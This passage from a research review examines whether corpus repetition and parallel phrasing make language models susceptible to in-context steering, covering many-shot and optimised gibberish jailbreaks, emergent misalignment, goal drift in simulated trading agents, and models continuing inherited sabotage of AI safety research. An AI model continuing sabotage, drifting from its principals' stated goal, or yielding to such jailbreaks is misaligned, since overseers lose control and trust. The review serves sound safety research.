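Marks and colleagues offer a single theory that would explain most of these results. In their account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, including various hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Post-training updates this distribution, with each training example acting as evidence about the assistant. Because the result is still a distribution, the text of a conversation can update it again. A many-shot jailbreak then works by giving overwhelming evidence that the assistant complies with every request. Emergent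 misalignment works the same way, because someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than a competent, honest programmer to be malicious in other ways.

The most persuasive behavioural evidence comes from inoculation prompting. If developers train a model on the same insecure code but change the user's messages to ask for it, the code no longer implies a malicious character, and the model does not become broadly misaligned. Liu and colleagues saw something similar within a prompt, where harmful question-and-answer pairs had no effect when labelled as negative examples.

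Marks and colleagues also cite two studies of model internals. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and both fine-tuning and examples in the prompt can move a model along them. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "assistant axis" that already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. Some emotional conversations push a model away from the assistant end of this axis. Other researchers have linked a persona feature to quotations from morally dubious characters in web text.

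The account does not easily explain jailbreaks that look like gibberish. An optimisation program can find strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why any character would be more helpful to a user who types one. Marks and colleagues suggest that such strings exploit bugs in the model, which still simulates the assistant, but badly. They may be right, but if any awkward result can count as a bug, the account becomes difficult to refute. Marks and colleagues do leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

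### Challenges from fine-tuned models

Three papers from 2026 suggest that emergent misalignment is more complicated than a switch to an evil persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data and measured how far each test prompt lay from that data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. If the models had switched entirely to an evil persona, the harmfulness of their answers should not depend so much on the topic.

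Li and colleagues then compared versions of four models that were fine-tuned on insecure code with versions that were only prompted. The average correlation was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 for models told to be evil, and +0.43 for models shown eight evil answers. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a prompted persona.

This is decent evidence that fine-tuning and prompting differ, though the average of −0.08 comes from values ranging from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. It is weaker evidence about how narrow examples in a prompt generalise, because the eight examples were evil answers to general questions, while the distances were measured from the insecure-code data. A better test would measure distance from the examples themselves. Even a clear decline with distance would not rule out character inference, because someone reckless about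 investments may be more likely to be reckless about mortgages than about friendships.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to portray distinct characters. They had models answer a morality questionnaire as each of 100 personas. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose an answer at either end of the scale 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent, but much of this change occurred with secure code too. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it may change which character the model portrays without damaging its ability to portray others.

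*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that some models that behave harmfully after fine-tuning identify themselves as a misaligned AI, while others do not. Models trained on risky financial advice recognised their most harmful answers as their own 99% of the time. A second group showed the opposite pattern, so a single villainous persona would not explain both groups.

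### Why agents drift

Goal drift differs from the cases above because the agent has an explicit instruction to return to. In the hardest version of the test by Arike and colleagues, the agent's final goal was to minimise its portfolio's emissions, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, then notice that it had and switch goals. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. For purchases, it measures how much smaller a share of the budget the agent puts into suitable stocks than in an undisturbed run. A separate score measures failure to sell unsuitable stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds.

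One explanation is that the instruction lies further back in a longer record. Another is that a longer record contains more examples of the agent pursuing something else. To test the first, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell. To test the second, they kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had said and done with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless responses, and the agents that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected.

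Arike and colleagues call this only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The drift score is also a problem, because an agent that copies random strings cannot call the trading tools and so gets the maximum score without pursuing any goal. The experiment therefore shows that copying alone can keep an agent from doing its task, but not that copying is why an agent keeps pursuing profit after being instructed to stop.

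Copying can also keep an agent working toward its goal. Agents with emphatic instructions could resist the emails and news stories by repeating their earlier choices when nothing required them to change direction.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to maximise profits and let it run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted towards green stocks. They then gave its record to a newer model, which ran the fund for ten more steps. In a second version, the record included a 32-step phase of minimising emissions, after which GPT-4o-mini should have switched to maximising profits. Ten steps after the switch was due, the newer model took over. They also tested reversing the goal in an agent's original instructions while leaving its record in place, and having a user's message openly contradict the instructions.

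| Model | Takes over after pressure | Takes over after a 32-step phase | Own goal reversed | User contradicts goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Recovers | Switches | Keeps goal in 100% of runs |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovers | Unreliable | Switches | Keeps goal in 100% of runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Knows goal, pursues it poorly | Unreliable | Switches | Mostly follows user |
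| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Unreliable | Switches | Mostly follows user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Knows goal, pursues it poorly | Unreliable | Switches | Better than without thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unreliable | Unreliable | Fails to switch | Mostly follows user |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Unreliable | Fails to switch | Best after the GPT models |

All of these models had resisted the same pressure when they ran the fund from the start, so resisting an argument is evidently easier than abandoning a course of action already in the context. However, every model that took over under pressure continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, and a different run might have changed the ranking. The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over under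 pressure.

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models a record of three plainly harmful actions and a choice between two safe and two harmful next steps. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step. When the instructions also asked for consistency with past behaviour, they chose one in 98%, 91% and 96% of scenarios, respectively. Smaller models from the same developers were much less affected, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14% and GPT-5.4 nano at 7%. The request for consistency had little effect by itself, since no model chose a harmful step in more than 8% of scenarios after a record of safe actions. After the harmful record, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose harmful steps 76% of the time even with neutral instructions, though this fell to 47% when the order of the options changed.

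In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude models longer and more realistic records, in which a research agent had begun to sabotage its work. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. No model began sabotage on its own, and AISI considers it unclear whether models that tend to continue sabotage are also more likely to start it. For Opus 4.7, at least, a harmful record seems to have little effect unless the prompt also includes an instruction to follow it.

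### A hard case

An agent instructed to maximise profits might inherit 30 steps of increasingly green investment, along with messages praising the fund's new direction, and then buy another solar company. It may be copying the previous purchases, or it may have inferred from them that it is a manager who cares about the climate. It may also have concluded, as human employees often sensibly do, that its employer has changed the goal without updating the instructions.

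Two changes to the experiment would help separate these possibilities. The first is to state, after the record of earlier purchases, that the goal has never changed and that those purchases were mistakes. An agent that had inferred a new goal should then return to profits, while one that copies should be slower to do so. The second is to ask the agent about something unrelated to investing where concern for the climate would matter, such as how a friend should travel on holiday. Only an agent that had taken on an environmentalist's character should answer differently. Neither study of goal drift ran this pair of tests.

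The existing transcripts do not all fit one explanation. In one of Menon and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-235B took over the fund and wrote approvingly of its commitment to sustainability, which fits a new persona or a new goal. In another, where it had run the fund from the start, it correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and identified two green holdings it could sell, but kept them because nobody had told it to sell. Many models behaved similarly after taking over from GPT-4o-mini in the 32-step version, putting new money into profitable stocks but keeping the old ones. A model that was only copying would have bought more green stocks, and one that had inferred a new goal would not have named profit as its objective. Reluctance to undo earlier decisions may describe these cases better than any of the three explanations.

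An agent's behaviour on a new kind of question is better evidence of its goal than what it says its goal is. Asking the agent worked fairly well in Arike and colleagues' experiments, since the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal, but the newer models often stated the right goal and failed to pursue it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found more generally that when models had only a description of a situation, their statements about how they would behave had a correlation of just 0.04 with what they did.

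### Does one susceptibility predict the others?

None of these studies measured all three behaviours on the same models, so the best available evidence comes from the few models that more than one study tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was susceptible to both Liu and colleagues' harmful examples and Rodríguez Salgado's harmful records, while GPT-5.5 resisted both unless the instructions asked for consistency. These results fit a common susceptibility, but they cover only two models.

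Other comparisons are evidence against it. Qwen3-235B was better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at keeping its goal when a user contradicted it, but worse at adopting a new goal when its own record conflicted with that goal. Model size has no consistent effect either. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples for a many-shot jailbreak, and the largest models in Rodríguez Salgado's test were the most affected by the request for consistency. But in Arike and colleagues' test, the more capable models were generally better at returning to their original goal. These studies used different models and tasks, so their results may conflict less than they appear to.

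Persona adoption, goal drift and many-shot jailbreaking probably share an origin in a loose sense, since all three depend on using earlier text to predict what comes next. It is much less clear that a change to the corpus that reduced one would reduce the others. An experiment that retrains models on altered data should therefore measure them separately, using questions like the examples in the prompt, questions unlike them, and an inherited record. Breaking up repetition in the corpus should mainly weaken the copying of meaningless strings. Changing which traits occur together in the characters it contains should mainly affect answers to questions unlike the examples. If either change affected all the measures by similar amounts, that would be good evidence for a single susceptibility.

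## Repetition and parallel phrasing as the source of pattern-following

Most text contains repetition. A news story about a strike names the union repeatedly, and a recipe puts its instructions in the same form. A model has to use what came earlier to predict such text well, so repetition is an obvious candidate for the corpus feature that leads models to follow patterns. Researchers have tested this by varying the amount of repetition in the training text and by stopping models from learning from the repeats. Their results support the premise that in-context learning comes from identifiable corpus features. They also suggest that models learn copying from exact repetition, but that the ability to work out a task from examples comes mostly from looser resemblances between phrases.

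### Measuring repetition in a short text

Repetition can mean several things. Consider this invented text of 20 words, counting each word as one token:

> The ferry left Oban at dawn. The ferry reached Mull at noon. Three hungry gulls followed the ferry all day.

Burstiness is the tendency of a word to appear in clusters instead of evenly across a corpus. If "ferry" makes up one word in 100,000 across the corpus, a 20-word passage should contain it 0.0002 times on average, so a passage that contains it three times is extremely bursty for that word. Three uses of "the" in the same passage would not be far above the expected number, which is about one, because "the" makes up roughly one word in 20 of English text.

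*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measures repeated word pairs in two ways. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Five of the 20 words are repeats (two of "the", two of "ferry" and one of "at"), so the frequency is 0.25. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same word as before. Both repeats of "the" are followed by "ferry" again. But "ferry" is followed by "left", then "reached", then "all", and "at" is followed by "dawn" and then "noon". The reliability is therefore two in five, or 0.4.

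Parallel structure is harder to count than repetition. "Left Oban at dawn" and "reached Mull at noon" share only the word "at", but both follow a template of verb, place and time. "A bus passed Leeds by night" is parallel to the first phrase without sharing any words with it.

Shuffling the 20 words does not change burstiness or frequency, which depend only on which words are present, but it can change reliability and parallel structure, which also depend on word order.

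| Property | In the ferry text | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness of "ferry" | 3 in 20 words, against 1 in 100,000 overall | Unchanged |
| Frequency | 5/20 = 0.25 | Unchanged |
| Reliability | 2/5 = 0.4 | Usually zero |
| Parallel structure | "left Oban at dawn", "reached Mull at noon" | Gone |

### Burstiness

The idea that burstiness in training data promotes in-context learning goes back to Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, who used pictures of handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence contained eight labelled characters followed by a ninth, whose label a small transformer had to predict. In bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could look up its label in the sequence instead of remembering it. With more bursty sequences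 in training, models became better at labelling unfamiliar characters from a few examples, and worse at recalling the labels they had seen in training. In-context learning also required many different characters in the training data, each fairly rare.

A mathematical analysis of induction heads suggests why both conditions matter. Attention heads let a transformer draw on earlier tokens, and an induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the training signal that builds an induction head is proportional to the number of times the relevant pair appears in the context, provided that unrelated pairs greatly outnumber it.

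Memory competes with this process. Once the model has memorised which word usually follows another, it needs an induction head only where memory fails, and the signal shrinks to a fraction

f + (1 − f) × v

of its original size. Here f is the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and v is how often a common token has an unusual successor. If f is 10% and v is 20%, the induction head receives only 28% of the signal it would have received without memorisation. Rare words therefore help because a model cannot memorise what follows them. The proof relies on several simplifications, such as fixing some of the weights that a real transformer would learn, so it is better as an explanation of the experiments than as a forecast for large models.

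The case for burstiness is weaker on real text. Developers usually fill each training sequence with several unrelated documents. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same documents but varied which ones shared a sequence. Grouping similar documents made the sequences slightly burstier and raised accuracy from 63.5% to 70.9% on seven classification tasks with examples in the prompt.

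But another comparison suggests that burstiness was not the cause. Of two further models with equally bursty sequences, the one that could not attend to text before the current document scored 70.5%, while the other scored 65.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that grouping similar documents may help because it reduces distraction from irrelevant text. If so, burstiness in a real corpus may only indicate that the context is useful.

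### Repeated word pairs and induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues directly studied the effect of repetition on induction heads. To detect these heads, they gave a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measured, during the second pass, how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Because the sequence was random, knowledge of English could not help. A head that always puts all its attention on that token scores 1.

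Researchers trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens from CC-100, a corpus of web pages. In one experiment, they cut the corpus into chunks of 64 tokens and chose chunks so that a set proportion contained a repeated word pair. With more repetition, the induction score rose more steeply and ended higher, but the rise began at about the same point in training. When only 30% of chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

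The timing depended on batch size, which is the number of sequences the model processes before each update to its weights, and on context size, the length of each sequence. For a batch size B and a context size C, induction heads form after about

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch, that is about 390 updates, or some 800 million tokens, which is very early in the pretraining of a modern model. Predicted and observed timings correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Longer contexts also produced stronger heads, probably because a longer passage contains more repeated pairs.

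The strength of the heads probably matters more for susceptibility than when they form, because any large model forms them long before training ends.

Aoyama and colleagues then looked for the minimum repetition that produces induction heads. They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of CC-100, set frequency and reliability to chosen values, and trained 60 small models on the results. A fairly sharp boundary separated the texts that produced induction heads from those that did not:

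reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At the ferry text's frequency of 0.25, the boundary is at a reliability of about 0.26. The text's reliability is 0.4, so by this formula a corpus with the same statistics would produce induction heads.

How reliably a repeated token was followed by the same token as before had more than twice as much influence on the formation of induction heads as how often tokens repeated. In one text, 10% of the tokens were repeats, and 90% of those repeats continued as before. In another, 90% were repeats, and only 10% of those continued as before. Both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs, but only the first produced induction heads. In the second, a model that predicted what follows a repeated token by copying what followed it earlier would be wrong nine times out of ten.

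Other properties of the text mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed for only one of the nine artificial languages that Aoyama and colleagues constructed. Like natural language, that language had a few very common words and many rare ones, its words fell into categories, and each word affected which word came next.

The formula's numbers do not carry over to real corpora. In chunks of 64 tokens from CC-100, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30 for induction heads to form, yet models trained on CC-100 at this length do form them. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the artificial text had repetition imposed only on the second half of each sequence, while the corpus averages cover whole sequences. The artificial text also spread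 its repetition evenly over the vocabulary, whereas names and set phrases may account for much of the repetition in real text. The more general finding that repeats must be both common enough and reliable enough seems more likely to hold than the exact curve.

A developer is also unlikely to cross the boundary by accident, because natural passages of 1,024 tokens without a single repeated pair are extremely rare. However, corpora differ in how repetitive they are. In passages of that length, the average reliability is 0.54 in the Pile, which mixes many kinds of text, 0.30 in Dolma, 0.29 in FineWeb and 0.14 in CC-100. Aoyama and colleagues did not compare models trained on these four corpora, so it is unclear whether a nearly fourfold difference in reliability produces a noticeable difference in the finished models. Corpus averages also don't identify the documents responsible, which is what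 influence functions are for.

### Parallel structure

Exact repetition cannot fully explain in-context learning. A model that sees several English words with their French translations has to translate a new word, which it can't do by copying the earlier answers. This is more like predicting "noon" in the ferry text, where the earlier sentence suggests what kind of word should come next without supplying the word itself.

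Chen and colleagues found a way to detect such resemblances automatically. If two phrases are examples of the same underlying task, practising one should make a model better at the other. In the ferry text, they would train a model for one step to predict "dawn" after "The ferry left Oban at". They would then check whether "noon" had become more likely after "reached Mull at". The strength of the parallel is

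log p(later word | its context), after the step − log p(later word | its context), before the step

If the probability of "noon" rose from 4% to 5%, the strength would be 0.22. Testing every pair separately would take far too much computation, so they trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time. On a sample of the corpus, the scores correlated at 0.71 with those from the slower method.

Chen and colleagues then took the strongest parallels and replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one, so a phrase about a ferry reaching Mull might end "at carpet". They continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the corrupted text. They then tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or recognising synonyms, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt, and measured how far accuracy exceeded random guessing.

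Corrupting parallel phrases reduced this margin by 51% on average, compared with 2% for random corruption. In the largest model, the margin was 38.7 percentage points with clean text, 41.2 with random corruption and 24.0 with corrupted parallels. This 38% drop was smaller than the 52% drop in the model with 345 million parameters, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to much larger models.

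Training on corrupted parallels weakened the models' ability to pick up a task from the prompt, but they could still do the tasks after fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them on 128 examples of each task, the largest model reached 62.4% if it had earlier been trained on corrupted parallels and 62.1% if it had been trained on random corruption.

Exact repetition was responsible for only part of the effect. Corrupting other parallels while leaving exact repeats intact still reduced accuracy by 38%. Corrupting words that were easier to predict with a longer context but were not part of a strong parallel reduced it by 17.5%. This is a tougher comparison than random corruption because it also destroys useful information, and corrupting parallel structure still reduced accuracy more.

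The two parallel phrases were typically far apart, by 343 tokens on average, which may help a model use examples far back in a prompt.

The experiment doesn't quite show that parallel structure is the source of in-context learning, because the models had finished their original training and already had the ability. Replacing parallel phrases with random words would then teach a model that earlier phrases are a bad guide to later ones. The experiment therefore shows that text can untrain the ability, which is slightly different from showing that a model would never have acquired it without parallel structure.

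The other difficulty is that the detection method flags any pair of phrases where training a model on one helps it predict the other. This can happen because the phrases share a subject, even if their wording differs. One of the paper's examples pairs "among Palestine" with "in Gaza". A developer who wanted to reduce parallel structure therefore could not rely on searching for sentences with the same grammar.

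### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, took the opposite approach, stopping a model from learning from exact repeats while leaving looser parallels alone. They were testing Olsson and colleagues' 2022 proposal that the sudden appearance of induction heads early in training marks the beginning of a wide range of in-context learning.

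They distinguish extractive tasks from abstractive ones. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt, as when a model has to pick the first of three listed words. In an abstractive task, the model has to supply an answer of its own, as when it names a country's capital after seeing examples with other countries. An induction head can only copy, so it can't produce an answer that isn't in the prompt.

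Their training method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads the same text as usual, but training excludes its prediction of any token that completes a word pair already present in the context. In the ferry text, training would exclude the second and third "ferry", because "the ferry" has appeared before, but would still include "noon", because "at noon" has not. The model therefore gains nothing from learning to copy pairs, but can still benefit from looser parallels.

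Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. They trained one normally and the other with HAPAX, which ignored 31.7% of the tokens.

The HAPAX model was much worse at copying than the ordinary model. At the end of training, its accuracy at continuing a random sequence of tokens that had begun to repeat was 66% lower. It also picked the first of three listed words only 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. On a test for induction heads much like the one described above, twelve of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads scored above 0.8, but only one of the HAPAX model's heads did.

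Having fewer tokens to learn from does not fully explain the collapse. A third model ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

The researchers still found abstractive learning when they tested for it on 34 tasks with five examples each. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples and a model can copy it. The researchers therefore ran every task again with the correct answer kept out of the examples.

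| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Questions about whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
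| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Overall, the two models did about equally well on the standard test, and the HAPAX model did better when the answer was kept out. Both began to learn these tasks at about the same point in training. So a model does not need strong induction heads, or their sudden appearance, to learn from examples in this way.

The three tasks with whole passages are the exception. In one of them, the model has to say whether a review is positive or negative. The ordinary model was right 64.6% of the time and the HAPAX model 17.4%. When the correct answer was kept out of the examples, so that all five carried the opposite label, the ordinary model was right 2.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 36.8%. Much of the ordinary model's apparent skill at judging reviews seems to have been copying labels from the prompt.

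This result is the closest the experiment comes to in-context steering. Five examples with the same label made the ordinary model answer wrongly almost every time, and the model that had not learned to copy was considerably harder to steer. Still, mislabelling a review is very different from giving a harmful answer that post-training has made unlikely.

The comparison is also biased because HAPAX teaches the model to avoid repetition as well as removing the incentive to copy. When a token has appeared before, HAPAX ignores cases where the same token follows it again and counts cases where a new one follows. Of the ten heads in the HAPAX model that attended most to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, six made that token less likely. Avoiding repetition helps when the correct answer is never in the prompt and hurts when it often is. The gap between 22.1% and 15.1% therefore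 probably overstates how much better the HAPAX model is at learning tasks, and the model's poor results on whole passages probably understate its ability.

A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that completed a pair merely similar to an earlier one, such as the same words with different spacing. It excluded 52.5% of the tokens, and accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out. This would be expected if abstractive learning develops from looser resemblances. However, the model also lost more than half its training signal, and Şahin and colleagues did not run a version that ignored the same number of random tokens.

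An early attempt to prevent copying penalised the attention pattern that induction heads use, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring token instead. A smaller model whose induction heads were reset whenever they formed grew about three times as many as an untreated model. The only method that worked was changing what the model gained from copying. This supports the premise that the ability comes from the training text, because a model that benefits from copying will apparently learn some way to do it.

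Different components, called function-vector heads, seem to perform the abstractive tasks. These heads carry a compact representation of the task the examples share. They still formed in the HAPAX model, and disabling them hurt its performance on these tasks more than disabling the heads that resemble induction heads.

Using HAPAX in practice would make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, its average prediction error on such text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the normal model and 2.70 for the one that ignored random tokens. Real text contains so much repetition that a model that cannot copy predicts it poorly. Users also rely on copying when they ask a model to reproduce a name or edit code.

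The main results come from one training run per condition. Two more runs with different random seeds showed similar trends, as did a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters. The models were weak by current standards, with accuracies around 20% on tasks that mostly require answers of a word or two. Learning that involves longer answers or more complex reasoning might depend on copying in ways these tests would miss.

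### From pattern-following to steering

The experiments by Chen and colleagues and Şahin and colleagues suggest that exact repeats and looser parallels in pretraining data contribute to different abilities. Removing the incentive to copy exact repeats destroys most copying but leaves abstractive learning largely intact, while corrupting looser parallels damages in-context learning even when the exact repeats remain.

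The division isn't exact. On one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, copying the input, accuracy fell by 82% when they corrupted only the looser parallels. But a model can fail this task and still be able to copy, because it must first infer from the examples that the task is to copy. Burstiness is harder to classify because it encourages induction heads in small models and in theoretical analyses but may have no separate effect in real corpora.

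None of these studies measured jailbreaks, personas or goal drift, and they tested models without post-training. They provide good evidence that corpus structure produces general pattern-following, but only indirect evidence that it affects susceptibility to steering. Linking the two requires assuming that steering works through these general abilities and that post-training does not cancel the effect of corpus structure.

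If both hold, the effect of changing the corpus should depend on the type of steering. Many-shot jailbreaking is mostly abstractive, because the harmful answer to a new question is not in the prompt. Reducing exact repetition in the corpus should then do little to prevent it, while reducing looser parallels should do more, probably by making each example count for less (a lower γ). That should also weaken useful in-context learning.

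Exact repetition should matter more where the model can reuse something from its context word for word. One example is an agent that keeps issuing the same trading command. A purer example comes from Arike and colleagues, who used random strings to confuse agents. Yes-or-no personality questions may be another, since the prompt already contains both possible answers, just as it contains the labels when a model classifies reviews. A study that measured susceptibility only with such questions might find a large effect of repetition that disappeared when the model had to write its own answers.

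Şahin and colleagues have published their models, so a direct test would take fairly little work. It would give the ordinary model and the HAPAX model the same post-training, then compare how their behaviour changes as the number of examples grows. If the same division applies to steering, the HAPAX model should be much harder to steer than the ordinary model on yes-or-no questions, but about as easy to steer when it has to write a full answer.

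## Influence functions and the tracing of induction heads to training documents

The experiments on repetition changed a property of the whole corpus, so they could not identify the documents from which a model learns to copy. Influence functions can rank individual documents by their estimated effect on a model. Researchers have used them to find the text that most promotes induction heads in small models, and have checked the rankings by removing or duplicating that text and retraining. A second method, based on Bayesian statistics, has produced similar evidence. Researchers have not yet used either method to trace a model's response to in-context steering back to its training data.

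### Deriving the influence function

Training adjusts a model's weights to minimise its average loss. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it. For text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the words that occur. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. When the average loss is at a minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Removing one example upsets this balance, so the weights that minimise the loss change slightly.

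The simplest case is a model with one parameter. Suppose a model predicts the weight of a bakery's loaves by giving the same number, θ, for every loaf, and its loss is the square of the error. The best θ is then the average weight of the training loaves. If there are 1,000 training loaves and they average 1 kg, the loss on a 0.8 kg training loaf has a gradient of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, and the loss on a 0.75 kg test loaf has a gradient of 0.5. The curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as θ increases, is 2 for every loaf.

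Without the 0.8 kg loaf, the remaining gradients add up to −0.4, or about −0.0004 per loaf. Since the curvature is 2, θ has to rise by 0.0002 to bring the slope back to zero. The test loaf's loss rises by 0.5 per unit of θ, so it increases by about 0.0001. Recomputing the average directly gives an increase of 0.00010014, which is very close to the estimate. Training on the light loaf had therefore lowered the model's loss on the light test loaf.

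An influence function applies the same reasoning to a model with any number of weights. Suppose a training example z gets a small extra weight ε, and let ∇L(z) be the gradient of the loss on z. At the new minimum, the average gradient plus the extra contribution ε∇L(z) must be zero. Moving the weights by Δθ changes the average gradient by about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, a table of curvatures with an entry for every pair of weights. So

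HΔθ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, and therefore Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the test loss, ∇f, gives the change in the test loss. The influence of z is that change per unit of ε:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

For the loaves, this is −0.5 × ½ × 0.4 = −0.1. Removing one of 1,000 examples means setting ε to −1/1,000, so the test loss changes by −0.1 × −0.001 = 0.0001, as before.

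In a large model, each gradient is a list with one number for every weight. An example gets a large score if it pushes the weights in directions that matter for the test loss. The inverse Hessian adjusts for how freely the weights can move. A push moves them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but the same push has little effect where the loss curves steeply, because moving the weights there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

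The quantity f can be anything that varies smoothly with the weights, not only a loss. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used the log probability of a particular answer. The meaning of the score's sign depends on f, so a helpful example has a negative score when f is a loss and a positive score when f is a quantity that should increase.

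### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian is far too large to compute for a language model. Even a model with 14 million weights, tiny by current standards, has a Hessian with 196 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore approximate the Hessian using eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC.

EK-FAC treats each layer separately and ignores the curvature between layers. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it has a million weights, and its full curvature table would have a trillion entries. The gradient of each weight is the activity of its input multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If the inputs and the output gradients vary independently, the large table can be reconstructed from two tables of a million entries each. One records which inputs tend to be active together, and the other records which output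 gradients tend to occur together. Inverting the two small tables gives the inverse of the large one.

In reality, the inputs and signals are not independent, so the reconstructed curvatures can be wrong. EK-FAC keeps the directions in weight space given by the two tables, but measures the curvature along each direction from the data. This takes another million numbers, for a total of three million instead of a trillion. Grosse and colleagues found its scores about as accurate as those of an older method that takes orders of magnitude longer, and applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Later work such as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still uses it.

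The remaining difficulty is computing a gradient for every candidate document, which for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues got more use from each document's gradient by comparing it with dozens of test gradients at once, but they could still search only a fraction of the corpus.

Grosse and colleagues' approach is poorly suited to induction heads. It holds the attention weights fixed and considers only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, whereas induction heads are attention heads. They also expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, because the scores describe small changes around a fully trained model. Induction heads form long before training ends.

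### The documents behind induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, get around both problems by analysing a single attention head during the part of training in which it forms. They replace the test loss with a measure of what that head does, and restrict the gradients and the Hessian to the head's own weights:

influence of z on the head = −∇probe · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The probe for an induction head uses sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats, and measures how strongly the head's output favours the token that followed the current one when the block first appeared. A training sample with a high score would make the head better at this copying.

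They applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and retrained the four smallest, which have 14 million to 160 million parameters. In the smallest model, they followed a head that formed between about steps 1,000 and 2,000, and scored all 1,024,000 text samples used to train the model during that interval. The influence was concentrated but not confined to a few documents, and the top tenth of samples accounted for up to half of the total.

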